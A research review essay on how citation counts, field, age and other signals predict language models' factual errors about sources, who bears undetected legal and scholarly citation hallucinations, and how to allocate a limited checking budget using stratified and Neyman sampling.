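A fact's field can matter more than its position in the network for predicting errors. In Sahu and colleagues' random selections, Llama 3 8B failed to recognise 37 percent of the facts from Wikipedia abstracts but 82 percent of those about drugs and diseases. That 45-point difference is much larger than the 7 points that the graph-based predictor gained over random choice. Not all of the difference comes from the field, because the graphs also contain different types of fact, but the field is still a good place to start when predicting errors.

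Language and jurisdiction probably matter for similar reasons, though none of these comparisons includes them. Courts mostly cite decisions from their own country, so raw counts from different countries aren't comparable. The best-known constitutional ruling in Estonia could easily have fewer citations than a routine American decision on procedure. Ranking each decision within its own country corrects for this, but it would put the top Estonian and American rulings both at the 100th percentile, although a model has almost certainly trained on far more text about the American one. A predictor would therefore need jurisdiction and language as separate inputs. Reputation within a country isn't a safe substitute, given how badly models did on the D.C. Circuit.

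### Stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes very little compute, but the answers are often useless. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy on scientific questions in models trained to follow instructions. The models mostly gave the same few high scores whether they were right or wrong.

Some newer models are better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two were better calibrated than the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped. But several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

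*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on answering questions from documents. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. If almost every answer gets the same score, the scores can't rank the answers, and even a mediocre outside signal such as a citation count would be more useful.

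### Agreement across repeated answers

Dahl and colleagues measured confidence by agreement across repeated answers. This works well for detecting guesses, since a model that lacks a fact will often guess differently each time, but it fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how poorly agreement between a model's answers detects errors that the model repeats. They generated 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.88 on the errors that varied and 0.46 on the repeated ones. The second figure is low partly because the researchers picked those errors for their consistency. But other methods also did worse on the repeated errors. The AUROC for answer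 probability, for instance, fell from 0.82 to 0.63.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors. Agreement may therefore become a weaker signal as models grow. GPT-4 already showed this problem on Supreme Court cases, where it often repeated the wrong justice's name.

Comparing different models is more promising. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Kandpal and colleagues' work suggests that different models may tend to lack the same facts, but they can still make different mistakes, and their disagreement then reveals the error.

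### Probes of internal states

A probe is a small program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is right. Probes were the best method in the table from Cheang and colleagues, and they still outperformed the alternatives on repeated errors in Tan and colleagues' tests. Probes need access to the model's internals, which the developers of most leading models don't give outsiders.

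Probes also add less than their raw scores suggest. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, internal activity improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 points over simple features of the question, such as its category. For obscure questions, it made predictions 2.5 points worse. The study notes that a model's internal activity need not record whether an answer is correct, because correctness also depends on the world.

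According to the summary in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one task worked on similar tasks but failed on different ones. Zhong and colleagues could predict a paper's citation count from a model's internal activity, so a probe for errors about papers might partly be detecting how famous the paper is.

### How age can create or hide an effect

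A comparison between highly cited and little-cited sources can mislead if the two groups differ in age. Citations make no difference in the first of these invented cases and a difference of 15 points in the second.

| Correct answers | Highly cited | Little-cited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** older sources | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 points |
| **Case 1:** recent sources | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 0 points |
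| **Case 1:** all sources | 72 of 100 (72%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | 24 points |
| **Case 2:** older sources | 48 of 80 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 15 points |
| **Case 2:** recent sources | 17 of 20 (85%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 15 points |
| **Case 2:** all sources | 65 of 100 (65%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 points |

In case 1, the model does badly on recent sources because its training text hardly mentions them. Recent sources also have few citations, so the little-cited group looks worse overall. In case 2, the model does badly on older sources, perhaps because most discussion of them never reached the web. Those sources have had the most time to collect citations, so their poor results cancel out the real advantage of being highly cited.

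Both patterns could affect the PageRank curve for Supreme Court decisions. Comparing sources from the same period or adjusting for year would solve this. Zhong and colleagues did this for papers, and the effect of citations remained strong.

The overall gap in case 1 is still real, so someone who only wants a warning sign could use it. But the publication year would give a better warning and is even easier to find.

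### Where centrality misleads

New sources are the most predictable exception, because they have had little time to collect citations. Current citation counts can also overstate how well a model knows a source, because they include citations made after the model's training data ends. A model whose training text ends in 2021 has no information about the 2022 decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which overruled *Roe*, however many courts have cited it since. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided this problem by counting Wikipedia page views only up to the end of the model's training data. Researchers could do the same with citations.

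Other sources are better known under another name. A model may explain the Slater determinant well and still fail to connect it with the title of Slater's 1929 paper, which physicists seldom cite. Court cases can change names as they move through the courts. Because the trial court's ruling in the *Dobbs* litigation is called *Jackson Women's Health Organization v. Currier*, much of the discussion of that dispute doesn't mention the ruling by name. Its citation count could therefore understate how much a model knows about it, at least for questions about the facts of the dispute.

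The law in a famous source can also change. Most of what people wrote about *Roe* and *Casey* dates from before the Court overruled them, so a high citation count may mean that the training text contains a lot of outdated discussion. Statutes have the same problem, since many of the provisions that Thai courts cite have since changed.

Updating a model with further training may damage other facts it had right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by teaching four open models false replacements for known facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then asked questions about connected facts that the models had answered correctly before the training. Between 21 and 52 percent of those answers became wrong, depending on the model, and the damage was greater when the correct answer was an entity with many incoming links. The training was unusually intense, with 150 questions and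 answers for each false fact, so ordinary updates may do much less harm. Still, the result suggests that prominence could make a fact both easier to learn and easier to damage later.

Finally, a model can confuse a well-known source with a similar one. The false associations in Cheang and colleagues' study are errors of this general kind, and they were most common for famous people. But fame is probably not the only cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examined cases where a model had to choose between two scientists and its separate answers about each left the choice open. In several settings, the model picked the more famous scientist less than half the time. Resemblance may matter more than fame, and citation counts don't measure resemblance. This may partly explain why models recognise some researchers far better than others with similar citation counts.

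## Who bears the errors about little-cited sources, and who notices them?

People who rely on little-cited sources may get more than their share of a model's errors and catch fewer of them. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Models make more errors about obscure sources than about central ones.
2. Fewer people know an obscure source well enough to notice an error about it.
3. Some people depend on obscure sources much more than others do.

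If all three are true, undetected errors fall most heavily on the people in the third premise.

The first premise has the best support, especially for scientific authors. Its main weakness is that a model can decline to answer or look the source up, so the premise is most likely to hold for models that answer from memory and rarely decline. The other two premises have had much less testing.

### An invented example

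Suppose people ask a model 1,000 questions. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Central sources | Middling sources | Obscure sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 700 | 250 | 50 |
| Error rate | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Errors | 70 | 100 | 35 |
| Chance that someone notices an error | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Undetected errors | 14 | 70 | about 33 |
| Undetected errors per 100 questions | 2 | 28 | about 67 |

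The error rate is highest for obscure sources, but most undetected errors are about middling ones, because people rarely ask about obscure sources. Someone who does ask 20 questions about obscure sources will get about 13 undetected errors on average, compared with 0.4 for someone who asks 20 about central sources.

This inequality would exist without the second premise, but the premise makes it worse. If people noticed half of the errors in every column, a question about an obscure source would still be seven times as likely to lead to an undetected error as a question about a central one. With the chances in the table, it is 33 times as likely.

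### Do people notice fewer errors about obscure sources?

No study seems to have measured how the chance of noticing an error changes with a source's citation count. Errors about little-cited sources are plausibly harder to notice, because an invented local ruling looks much like a real one. Cronkite News (2025) describes a Social Security appeal in Arizona whose brief cited *Brown v. Colvin*, *Wofford v. Berryhill* and *Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*. None of the three cases exists, but each citation had a case number and the initials of a real judge on the local federal court. Thousands of real cases have names like these, so most readers would see nothing odd. An invented Supreme Court ruling on abortion would be much easier to spot.

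Experts also miss invented sources in their own fields, which suggests that attention may matter more than knowledge. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and reports that three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The sample contains only accepted papers, so it can't show how many fabrications reviewers caught in papers they rejected.

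Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated how many hallucinated references survive to publication. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), they checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against several databases. Some references failed to match even before chatbots arrived, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the rise since then as hallucination. They followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to publication and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references were still in the journal version, so authors, reviewers and editors together had removed only about 15 percent.

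An 80 percent chance of noticing errors about central sources may therefore be optimistic. If people noticed only 5 percent of errors in every column of the invented example, the undetected errors would number about 67, 95 and 33, and central sources would account for a third of them instead of an eighth. But invented references are an imperfect guide, because nobody can know a paper that doesn't exist, and a false statement about a famous real paper should be easier to spot.

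In law, noticing errors also depends on being able to search a complete database, where anyone can check whether a case exists without having heard of it. Liu and colleagues point out that the official system for American federal court records charges by the page, and that commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. Free collections have gaps, which cause both false alarms and missed errors. The researchers' test set contained 132 correct citations that a lookup in the free database CourtListener failed to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of these as hallucinations, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent.

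Canada has a single free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so a Canadian tribunal was able to say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Such a database makes a made-up case about as easy to expose in an obscure area of law as in a famous one. Finding out that a real case doesn't support the claim attached to it takes more work, because someone has to read the decision.

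### Who depends on obscure sources?

Dahl and colleagues argue that legal hallucinations are most dangerous for the people who could benefit most from free legal information, those who are poor or have no lawyer. They name four groups at particular risk: people who file in lower courts or less prominent jurisdictions, people who need more complex information, people whose questions rest on a mistaken premise, and people who can't judge how far to trust the answer. Someone without a lawyer could easily belong to all four.

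Many people go to court without a lawyer. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), at least one party had no lawyer in 27 percent of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019. The same was true of about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year. In New York eviction proceedings in 2013, 98 percent of tenants had no lawyer.

More people have gone to court without a lawyer since chatbots became available. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that, in about 2.8 million federal civil filings, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 to 16.94 percent. Cohen-Sasson also checked these plaintiffs' complaints in civil rights and some other statutory cases for wording that suggested AI use. After subtracting the rate of false alarms in older complaints, Cohen-Sasson estimated that AI had helped draft 13.9 percent of those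 not written on a standard form. Use may be higher in some state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of 2026 civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt-collection cases.

None of this shows that people without lawyers need more obscure sources than other litigants do. A large company in the same district court depends on the same local rulings, and a tenant's defence may rest on one well-known statute. Dahl and colleagues inferred the danger to unrepresented people from the models' error rates and did not study what these people ask. Their evidence about lower courts is also mixed, since GPT-4 often answered questions about district court decisions slightly more accurately than questions about court of appeals decisions.

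The argument is stronger if it is about who can check for errors. A company's lawyers subscribe to Westlaw or Lexis and are trained to read what they find there. A tenant without a lawyer usually has neither the subscription nor the training, and so is less likely to notice an error about any source, obscure or famous.

### Who files invented citations?

Court records offer a partial test. The fullest list is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

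People without lawyers account for about 60 percent of the cases, and this share has changed little:

- In October 2025, the database listed 160 American cases involving self-represented litigants, and Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, counted 114 involving lawyers.
- In April 2026, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), one such tracker had 803 self-represented litigants, 509 lawyers and 16 judges among its 1,345 incidents.
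- For American cases from January to late July 2026, Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives 405 self-represented litigants and 256 lawyers.

In state courts, where most civil cases involve someone without a lawyer, 60 percent would not be surprising. Federal courts are different. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 American cases at the start of June, about 720 of them federal and 340 state, with 60 percent (about 635) from self-represented litigants. Even if every one of the state cases came from a self-represented litigant, that would leave 295 of the 720 federal cases, or 41 percent. This is well above the 17 percent of federal civil plaintiffs who now have no lawyer. (The comparison is rough, because the database also includes defendants and some cases that aren't civil lawsuits.)

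People without lawyers are therefore overrepresented, at least in federal court. They may use chatbots more, check the output less, or attract more suspicion from judges, and the records aren't detailed enough to tell these explanations apart.

Pfefferkorn found that 90 percent of the law firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers, though two had more than 1,000. Small firms dominate the American profession, so 90 percent could be close to their normal share, but Pfefferkorn gives no figure for comparison. In at least one well-known case, limited access to sources may have mattered. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 Manhattan case, said that their limited research subscription had made it hard to find federal precedents.

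Many of the disputes were small. Warren (2025), in *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings*, describes 22 American cases from about a month in the summer of 2025. They included a divorce, a personal bankruptcy, and a family's fight with a school board in which the family's filings cited 42 authorities that don't exist.

These records are a weak test of the first premise. They show who submitted false citations to a court, but not whether the model invented them because the relevant law was obscure. A fabricated case has no citation count, and nobody seems to have checked whether the filers were looking for obscure law when the model invented it.

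### Who catches them?

Opposing lawyers catch some invented citations and judges catch others, but there seems to be no published count of how many each group catches. Opponents have a financial reason to look. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. But opponents don't always check. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes a judge who was dismayed that lawyers had cited nonexistent cases and that the opposing lawyers had not read them.

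If neither side has a lawyer, as in many divorces, the judge may be the only person able to notice an invented citation. Most such cases are in state courts, which seem to be underrepresented in the records. State courts handle the vast majority of American civil cases but account for only a third of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Lexis and Westlaw attach warnings to decisions that discuss invented citations. UNC Law Library found that state and territorial courts wrote 24 percent of the decisions Lexis flagged and 19 percent of those Westlaw flagged. State trial courts often rule without publishing an opinion, so invented citations there may go unrecorded even when a judge spots them.

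The harm from an error also depends on who notices it and when. A litigant who finds a false citation before filing can delete it, but may lose the case if the judge finds it. Charlotin lists a 2023 case in Maine in which a self-represented litigant's filing cited two invented cases. The court then dismissed the litigant's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's costs. The hypothetical example counts only undetected errors, so it leaves out this kind of harm.

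### Is the problem small, and is it shrinking?

Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, and the few thousand known cases are a tiny fraction of the world's litigation. But the database omits false citations that nobody caught, which are the ones the second premise is about. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) adds that such errors may be hard to correct later because courts build on earlier decisions.

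The number of recorded cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, and Charlotin largely credits better models. Some of the fall may be an illusion, because many cases enter the database late. In January 2026 it contained 719 cases, but by November it contained 944 dated before 2026. A few dozen of the 225 extra cases could date from the last two weeks of 2025, which the January count missed, but most must be late additions. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

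### Would everyone end up citing the same cases?

Dahl and colleagues also worry about legal monoculture. If models are more accurate about California law than Wyoming law, or about one justice's opinions than another's, they may give every user the same narrow picture of the law. Developers build many products on the same few models, so these products could all inherit the bias.

The models tend to attribute far too many opinions to a few justices, which is some evidence for this. But that evidence comes from wrong answers to test questions, and the worry is about what people end up reading and citing.

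Liu and colleagues' drafting tests are closer to real use and suggest the opposite, since GPT-4o cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. Such cases may make for better arguments, but Liu and colleagues note that they are harder to verify. A move away from monoculture could therefore leave more errors undetected, even if the error rate stays the same.

This doesn't settle the question, because a model could recommend the same little-known cases to everybody, and the median citation count of those cases would still be low. The study also didn't compare the models' choices with those of human lawyers. To test for monoculture, researchers could give the same legal problem to many lawyers, some with a model and some without, and count how many different cases each group cites.

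### Countries, languages and small research fields

Models are also less accurate about some parts of the world, according to a research survey by Badhe and colleagues. In one test, models could rank American holidays by popularity but did much worse with those of sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Performance also drops sharply in languages with little text online, such as Amharic and Sepedi. This is partly because models process text in fragments chosen mainly to suit English, so they break words in other languages into many small pieces that are harder to learn from.

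The script people write in can matter as well as the language. People in India often type their languages in the Latin alphabet. Models respond less well to these messages than to the same messages in the native script, even when they seem to interpret the request correctly. Someone who writes this way could therefore get worse answers even about a source that the model usually describes accurately.

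These tests cover general knowledge and language, so they support the first premise only by analogy. The second premise may not hold for countries. A Kenyan lawyer knows Kenya's leading constitutional cases and would notice an error about one of them, although the cases have few citations by American standards. People who build and test the models elsewhere are the least likely to notice, along with foreigners who need to know Kenyan law.

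PsyPost's *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors* describes research in which these problems were most common when the topic was obscure. A specialist in a small research field may know every paper in it and spot an invented one at once, but a student or a researcher from another field probably would not.

Zhao and colleagues found that papers with hallucinated references had senior authors who had published 27 to 73 percent fewer earlier papers than comparable authors, depending on the collection. Hallucinated references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team, perhaps because fewer people read the draft. Inexperienced researchers may be less likely to notice a false reference, but they may also use chatbots more.

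### Do models make famous sources more famous?

The gap between central and obscure sources could keep widening. Models recommend well-known papers, researchers cite them, the papers become better known, and the next models learn even more about them. Measurements support some of these steps, but the others are conjecture.

In tests, models have repeatedly preferred highly cited papers, so the first step is well supported. For the second step, Zhao and colleagues looked at authors named in hallucinated references. Those whose names matched real researchers had on average 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than authors named in comparable real references. The matching method might partly explain this difference, because the team accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's own work, and someone who has published on many subjects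 is more likely to fit by chance.

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist adds nothing to a real paper's citation count. Hallucinated references are also rare, making up between 0.2 and 1.9 percent of all references in August 2025, depending on the collection. The loop would therefore have to work mainly through real papers that models recommend.

Zhao and colleagues took papers that contained hallucinated references and compared their real references with those in other papers from the same month and subfield, with reference lists of the same length. The papers with hallucinated references cited more prominent authors. The researchers call this result suggestive. One reason for caution is that people who write such papers tend to be less experienced, and newcomers may cite prominent authors whether or not they use a chatbot.

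Nobody seems to have measured the final step, in which new models learn from papers that older models helped to write. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn the hallucinations of current ones, since developers often train on the same open collections. That is plausible, but developers also filter their data. No one has shown how much this training shifts a newer model's knowledge towards central sources. It is also unclear how much models add to the existing tendency, since researchers found famous papers first long before chatbots.

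False sources can also enter the databases people use to check references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries on Google Scholar that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Someone who looks up such a reference may conclude it is real.

Something similar happened in law, but publishers stopped it. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the sanctions ruling. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis at first included the full text of the fake case, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days, both removed the text and added disclaimers. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, and it did so as an example of a hallucination. *Varghese* was the most notorious fake case in the country, though, and a less famous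 one might have stayed in the databases much longer.

### Do errors about obscure sources matter less?

Many sources are obscure because they deserve to be. If a model gets the author of a forgotten paper wrong, or misstates a ruling no court has needed in 50 years, the error may harm nobody. On this view, models are most accurate where accuracy matters most. Even Dahl and colleagues find it encouraging that models do best on Supreme Court cases, since those precedents apply most widely.

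A citation count measures how often other people have needed a source, but an obscure ruling can still decide someone's case. Dahl and colleagues point out that knowledge of the local district court may be more useful to most litigants than knowledge of the Supreme Court.

The strength of this reply depends on the kind of ruling. A federal court of appeals binds every district court in its circuit, so one of its decisions can settle a case even if hardly anyone has cited it. An order in a person's own case binds that person, and it may have no citations. District court opinions generally don't bind other judges, even in the same district. They are useful mainly as a guide to how local judges think, so an error about one will often do less damage.

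In the invented example, 70 errors about middling sources and about 33 errors about obscure ones went undetected. The errors about obscure sources would do more harm in total if, on average, each did more than 2.1 times as much harm as an error about a middling source. That could easily be true when a tenant misses a binding local ruling, but it is almost certainly false when a student gets a page number wrong in the reference to a forgotten paper.

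## Where should a limited budget for checking go?

People may spot-check a model's answers to estimate how often it is wrong, find as many errors as possible, or prevent the most harm. Citation counts can help with each aim, but the best sources to check depend on the aim.

Suppose a model has given one answer about each of 10,000 sources: 1,000 central ones, 4,000 middling ones and 5,000 obscure ones. Its error rates are 10, 40 and 70 percent respectively, as in the invented example of undetected errors, so it is wrong about 5,200 sources, or 52 percent. The checker doesn't know these error rates and can make only 300 checks.

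### Estimating the overall error rate

The simplest method is to draw 300 sources at random from the whole collection. The draw might by chance include too many obscure sources, which would make the model look worse than it is. Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing the number of checks in each band. The overall estimate is the average of the bands' error rates, weighted by the number of sources in each band.

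Proportional allocation gives a band with 40 percent of the sources 40 percent of the checks. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, sends more checks to bands where the outcome is harder to predict:

$$n_h = n \times \frac{N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}}{\sum_k N_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

Here n is the total number of checks, n_h is the number of checks in band h, N_h is the number of sources in the band, and p_h is the band's error rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome. It is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, in which case a single check would reveal the band's error rate. It is highest, at 0.5, if the model is wrong half the time.

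| | Central | Middling | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources (N) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 10% | 40% | 70% | 52% |
| Square root of p(1 − p) | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.458 | |
| N times the square root | 300 | 1,960 | 2,291 | 4,551 |
| Checks, proportional allocation | 30 | 120 | 150 | 300 |
| Checks, Neyman allocation | 20 | 129 | 151 | 300 |

The variance of an estimate measures how much it would change from one sample to the next. For a simple random sample, it is 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496, divided by 300. With proportional allocation, only the variation within bands counts, so the 0.2496 becomes

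$$0.1 \times 0.09 + 0.4 \times 0.24 + 0.5 \times 0.21 = 0.21$$

which is 16 percent lower. Neyman allocation lowers it to 0.207, a reduction of 17 percent. A simple random sample would need about 357 checks to match the precision of 300 proportional ones, but proportional allocation would need only 304 to match Neyman allocation.

Neyman allocation adds so little because the two large bands have nearly the same standard deviation. It would help more with a better model. If the error rates were 1, 2 and 20 percent, Neyman allocation would put 11, 63 and 226 checks in the three bands and cut the variance by 27 percent compared with simple random sampling. Proportional allocation would cut it by 9 percent.

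### What if the guesses are wrong?

Neyman allocation requires the error rates, which the checks are supposed to measure, so someone has to guess them first. Active testing methods use such guesses to choose which answers to check. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, showed that a smaller, cheaper model can supply the guesses and doesn't need updating as results come in.

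Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a small model answer each question ten times. They grouped the questions into five bands by how much the answers varied, and used the agreement among the answers to estimate each band's standard deviation. On 3,000 academic questions, proportional allocation reduced the squared error of the estimate by about 9 percent compared with simple random sampling, and their version of Neyman allocation reduced it by 16 percent. Across four benchmarks, their method needed 15 to 28 percent fewer checks than simple random sampling to reach the same precision.

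Differences of a few points in these results could be noise. With 100 checks, for example, the method did better than an allocation based on the true standard deviations, even though that allocation should be the best possible.

Allocating checks by guesswork can also backfire. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using a task similar to citation checking. Nineteen systems had each answered the same 1,000 questions, and people had judged whether the evidence each system cited supported its answer. The researchers hid these judgements, sorted each system's answers into ten bands by an automatic score, and then revealed 250 per system.

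Allocating checks by the automatic scores instead of proportionally reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effects ranged from a 49.5 percent reduction to a 71.7 percent increase. In the worst case, the automatic scorer rated every answer in the top band as almost certain to be supported, although people had judged only 77 percent of them to be supported. As a result, that band received five checks instead of 25.

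A citation-based rule could fail in the same way if it assumed that a model is almost never wrong about famous sources. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation, and the worked example gives little reason to depart from it. They also found that using too many bands can make the estimate worse. On another dataset, spreading 100 checks over 40 bands left 30 of the bands with only two checks each, and using half as many bands per group gave a better estimate.

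### Finding as many errors as possible

A checker who wants to find errors should start with the sources the model is most likely to get wrong. In the example, 300 checks of obscure sources would find about 210 errors, compared with 156 under proportional allocation. But those checks don't measure the error rate in the other bands, so someone who mistook the result for the overall error rate would report 70 percent instead of 52.

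Even 210 errors are only 4 percent of the 5,200 in the collection. If a model is wrong about 70 percent of the sources in a band, it makes more sense to look up every answer in that band, as the popularity-based lookup described earlier did, than to check a few.

Uncited sources all have the same citation count, so a checker needs other signals to choose among them, such as the publication date, the field, the model's confidence or the graph-based predictor of Sahu and colleagues.

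Finding errors can also help correct a model. Sahu and colleagues trained their models on facts the predictor had chosen, then tested them on other facts from the same graphs. The models' average score rose from 49.9 to 67.7 percent, compared with 60.5 percent after training on randomly chosen facts. Because the test again used only true statements, some of the improvement could come from the models becoming more likely to answer "true" to any statement.

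### Preventing the most harm

Some errors never affect anyone, and readers catch others in time. A checker who wants to prevent harm could rank sources by

$$\text{priority} = \frac{u \times p \times s \times (1-d)}{c}$$

where u is how often people will use the answer, p is the chance that it is wrong, s is the harm an undetected error would do, d is the chance that someone else will notice the error in time, and c is the cost of the check.

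Suppose a legal database stores one answer per source and shows it to everyone who asks, with the same mix of questions and chances of detection as in the undetected-error example. If all errors are equally severe and all sources cost the same to check and correct, checking and correcting all 1,000 central sources would prevent 14 undetected errors per 1,000 questions. Doing the same for 1,000 middling sources would prevent 17.5, and for 1,000 obscure ones about 6.7.

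The ranking changes if a chatbot writes a new answer for each person. Each check then protects one person, so u is 1 in every band and obscure sources rank first.

| Aim | Measure | Central | Middling | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the error rate | Neyman checks per 1,000 sources | 20 | 32 | 30 |
| Find errors | Errors found per 100 checks | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Prevent harm from stored answers | Undetected errors prevented per 1,000 questions, for each 1,000 sources checked | 14 | 17.5 | 6.7 |
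| Prevent harm from new answers | Undetected errors prevented per 100 answers checked | 2 | 28 | 67 |

With stored answers, obscure sources would be the first to check only if an undetected error about one did more than 2.6 times as much harm as an error about a middling source. That could be true of rulings that decide people's cases, but obscure sources may also cost more to check. If each check cost twice as much, the error would have to do more than five times as much harm.

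These averages hide large differences within each band. If a tenants' advice service relies on an obscure local ruling every day, that ruling should be near the top of the list. Database owners could find such sources in their records of what people look up.

### A random share in every band

Whatever the main aim, some checks should go to randomly chosen sources in every band. Otherwise the checker won't notice if the model starts making errors where they expected none. Very small samples aren't much use for this, because if 20 checks of central sources turn up no errors, the true error rate could still be about 14 percent.

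A checker who mainly wants to find errors could spread 60 of the 300 checks over the bands in proportion to their size and use the other 240 on randomly chosen obscure sources. The bands would then get 6, 24 and 270 checks. This would find about 199 errors, only 11 fewer than checking obscure sources alone, and would also allow an estimate of the overall error rate.

About 66 percent of the checked answers will be wrong, because the sample overrepresents obscure sources. To correct for this, the checker divides each error by its source's chance of selection. An error in the central or middling band had a 0.6 percent chance, so it counts as about 167 errors. An error in the obscure band had a 5.4 percent chance, so it counts as about 18.5. On average, the weighted total is 5,200 errors, which gives the correct error rate of 52 percent.

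However, the estimate is less precise because some of the weights are large. Its standard error is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 under proportional allocation. One more error among the six central sources would raise the estimate by 1.7 points.

The problem is worse when a method gives every answer its own selection probability. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that two such methods did no better than simple random sampling, because they sometimes gave a very low chance of selection to an answer that turned out to be wrong. Their own method samples evenly within bands and adds a constant to each band's estimated standard deviation. With the constant they chose, a band with no predicted variation still gets at least 60 percent as many checks per question as the most uncertain band.

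In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) give each answer its own probability of being selected for checking, but mix in a small share of purely random selection so that no probability gets too close to zero. They tested this on tabular data and images, not on language models.

### A new model needs new estimates

Error rates measured on one model may not predict another model's well. Smith and colleagues found that 37 of their 38 models suggested better references on topics with more published work, with a median correlation of 0.55 between reference quality and topic size. But the correlation was close to zero for Grok 3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a checking rule based on topic size would have been nearly useless for them. DeepSeek's correlation was low largely because it did well on most topics, though it scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout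 prevention, compared with 0.90 on climate change.

A small pilot sample can supply new error rates, but reusing its results in the final estimate can make that estimate look more certain than it is. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used pilot results to allocate the remaining checks and then pooled both sets of results, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. A cautious checker could use the pilot only for planning, though the final estimate would be somewhat less precise.

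### What happens when people know the rule?

The methods in these studies assume that the answers stay the same whatever the checking rule, but people may change how they work once they know the rule. Suppose a law firm announces that it will check only citations to cases that fewer than 100 other decisions have cited. A lawyer in a hurry may then stop reading the widely cited cases. In the undetected-error example, if the chance of noticing an error about a central source fell from 80 to 40 percent, undetected errors about these sources would triple, from 14 to 42 per 1,000 questions.

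The lawyer could also replace an obscure but relevant case with a famous one that fits less well, to avoid the check. Similarly, a developer could improve a model only on the kinds of source that a public test covers.

The rule is unlikely to stay secret for long, so a better defence is to announce that every band gets some checks without saying which sources will be checked. The random checks would also show whether error rates were rising in the least-checked bands.

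### What can automated checkers do?

Automated checkers can save a lot of work if they are accurate enough. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had verified the references by hand and found problems in 33, from incorrect titles to sources that nobody could trace.

| Tool | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
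|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but also flagged half of the good references. HalRef flagged about three-quarters of both the good and the bad references, so its flags were no better than chance.

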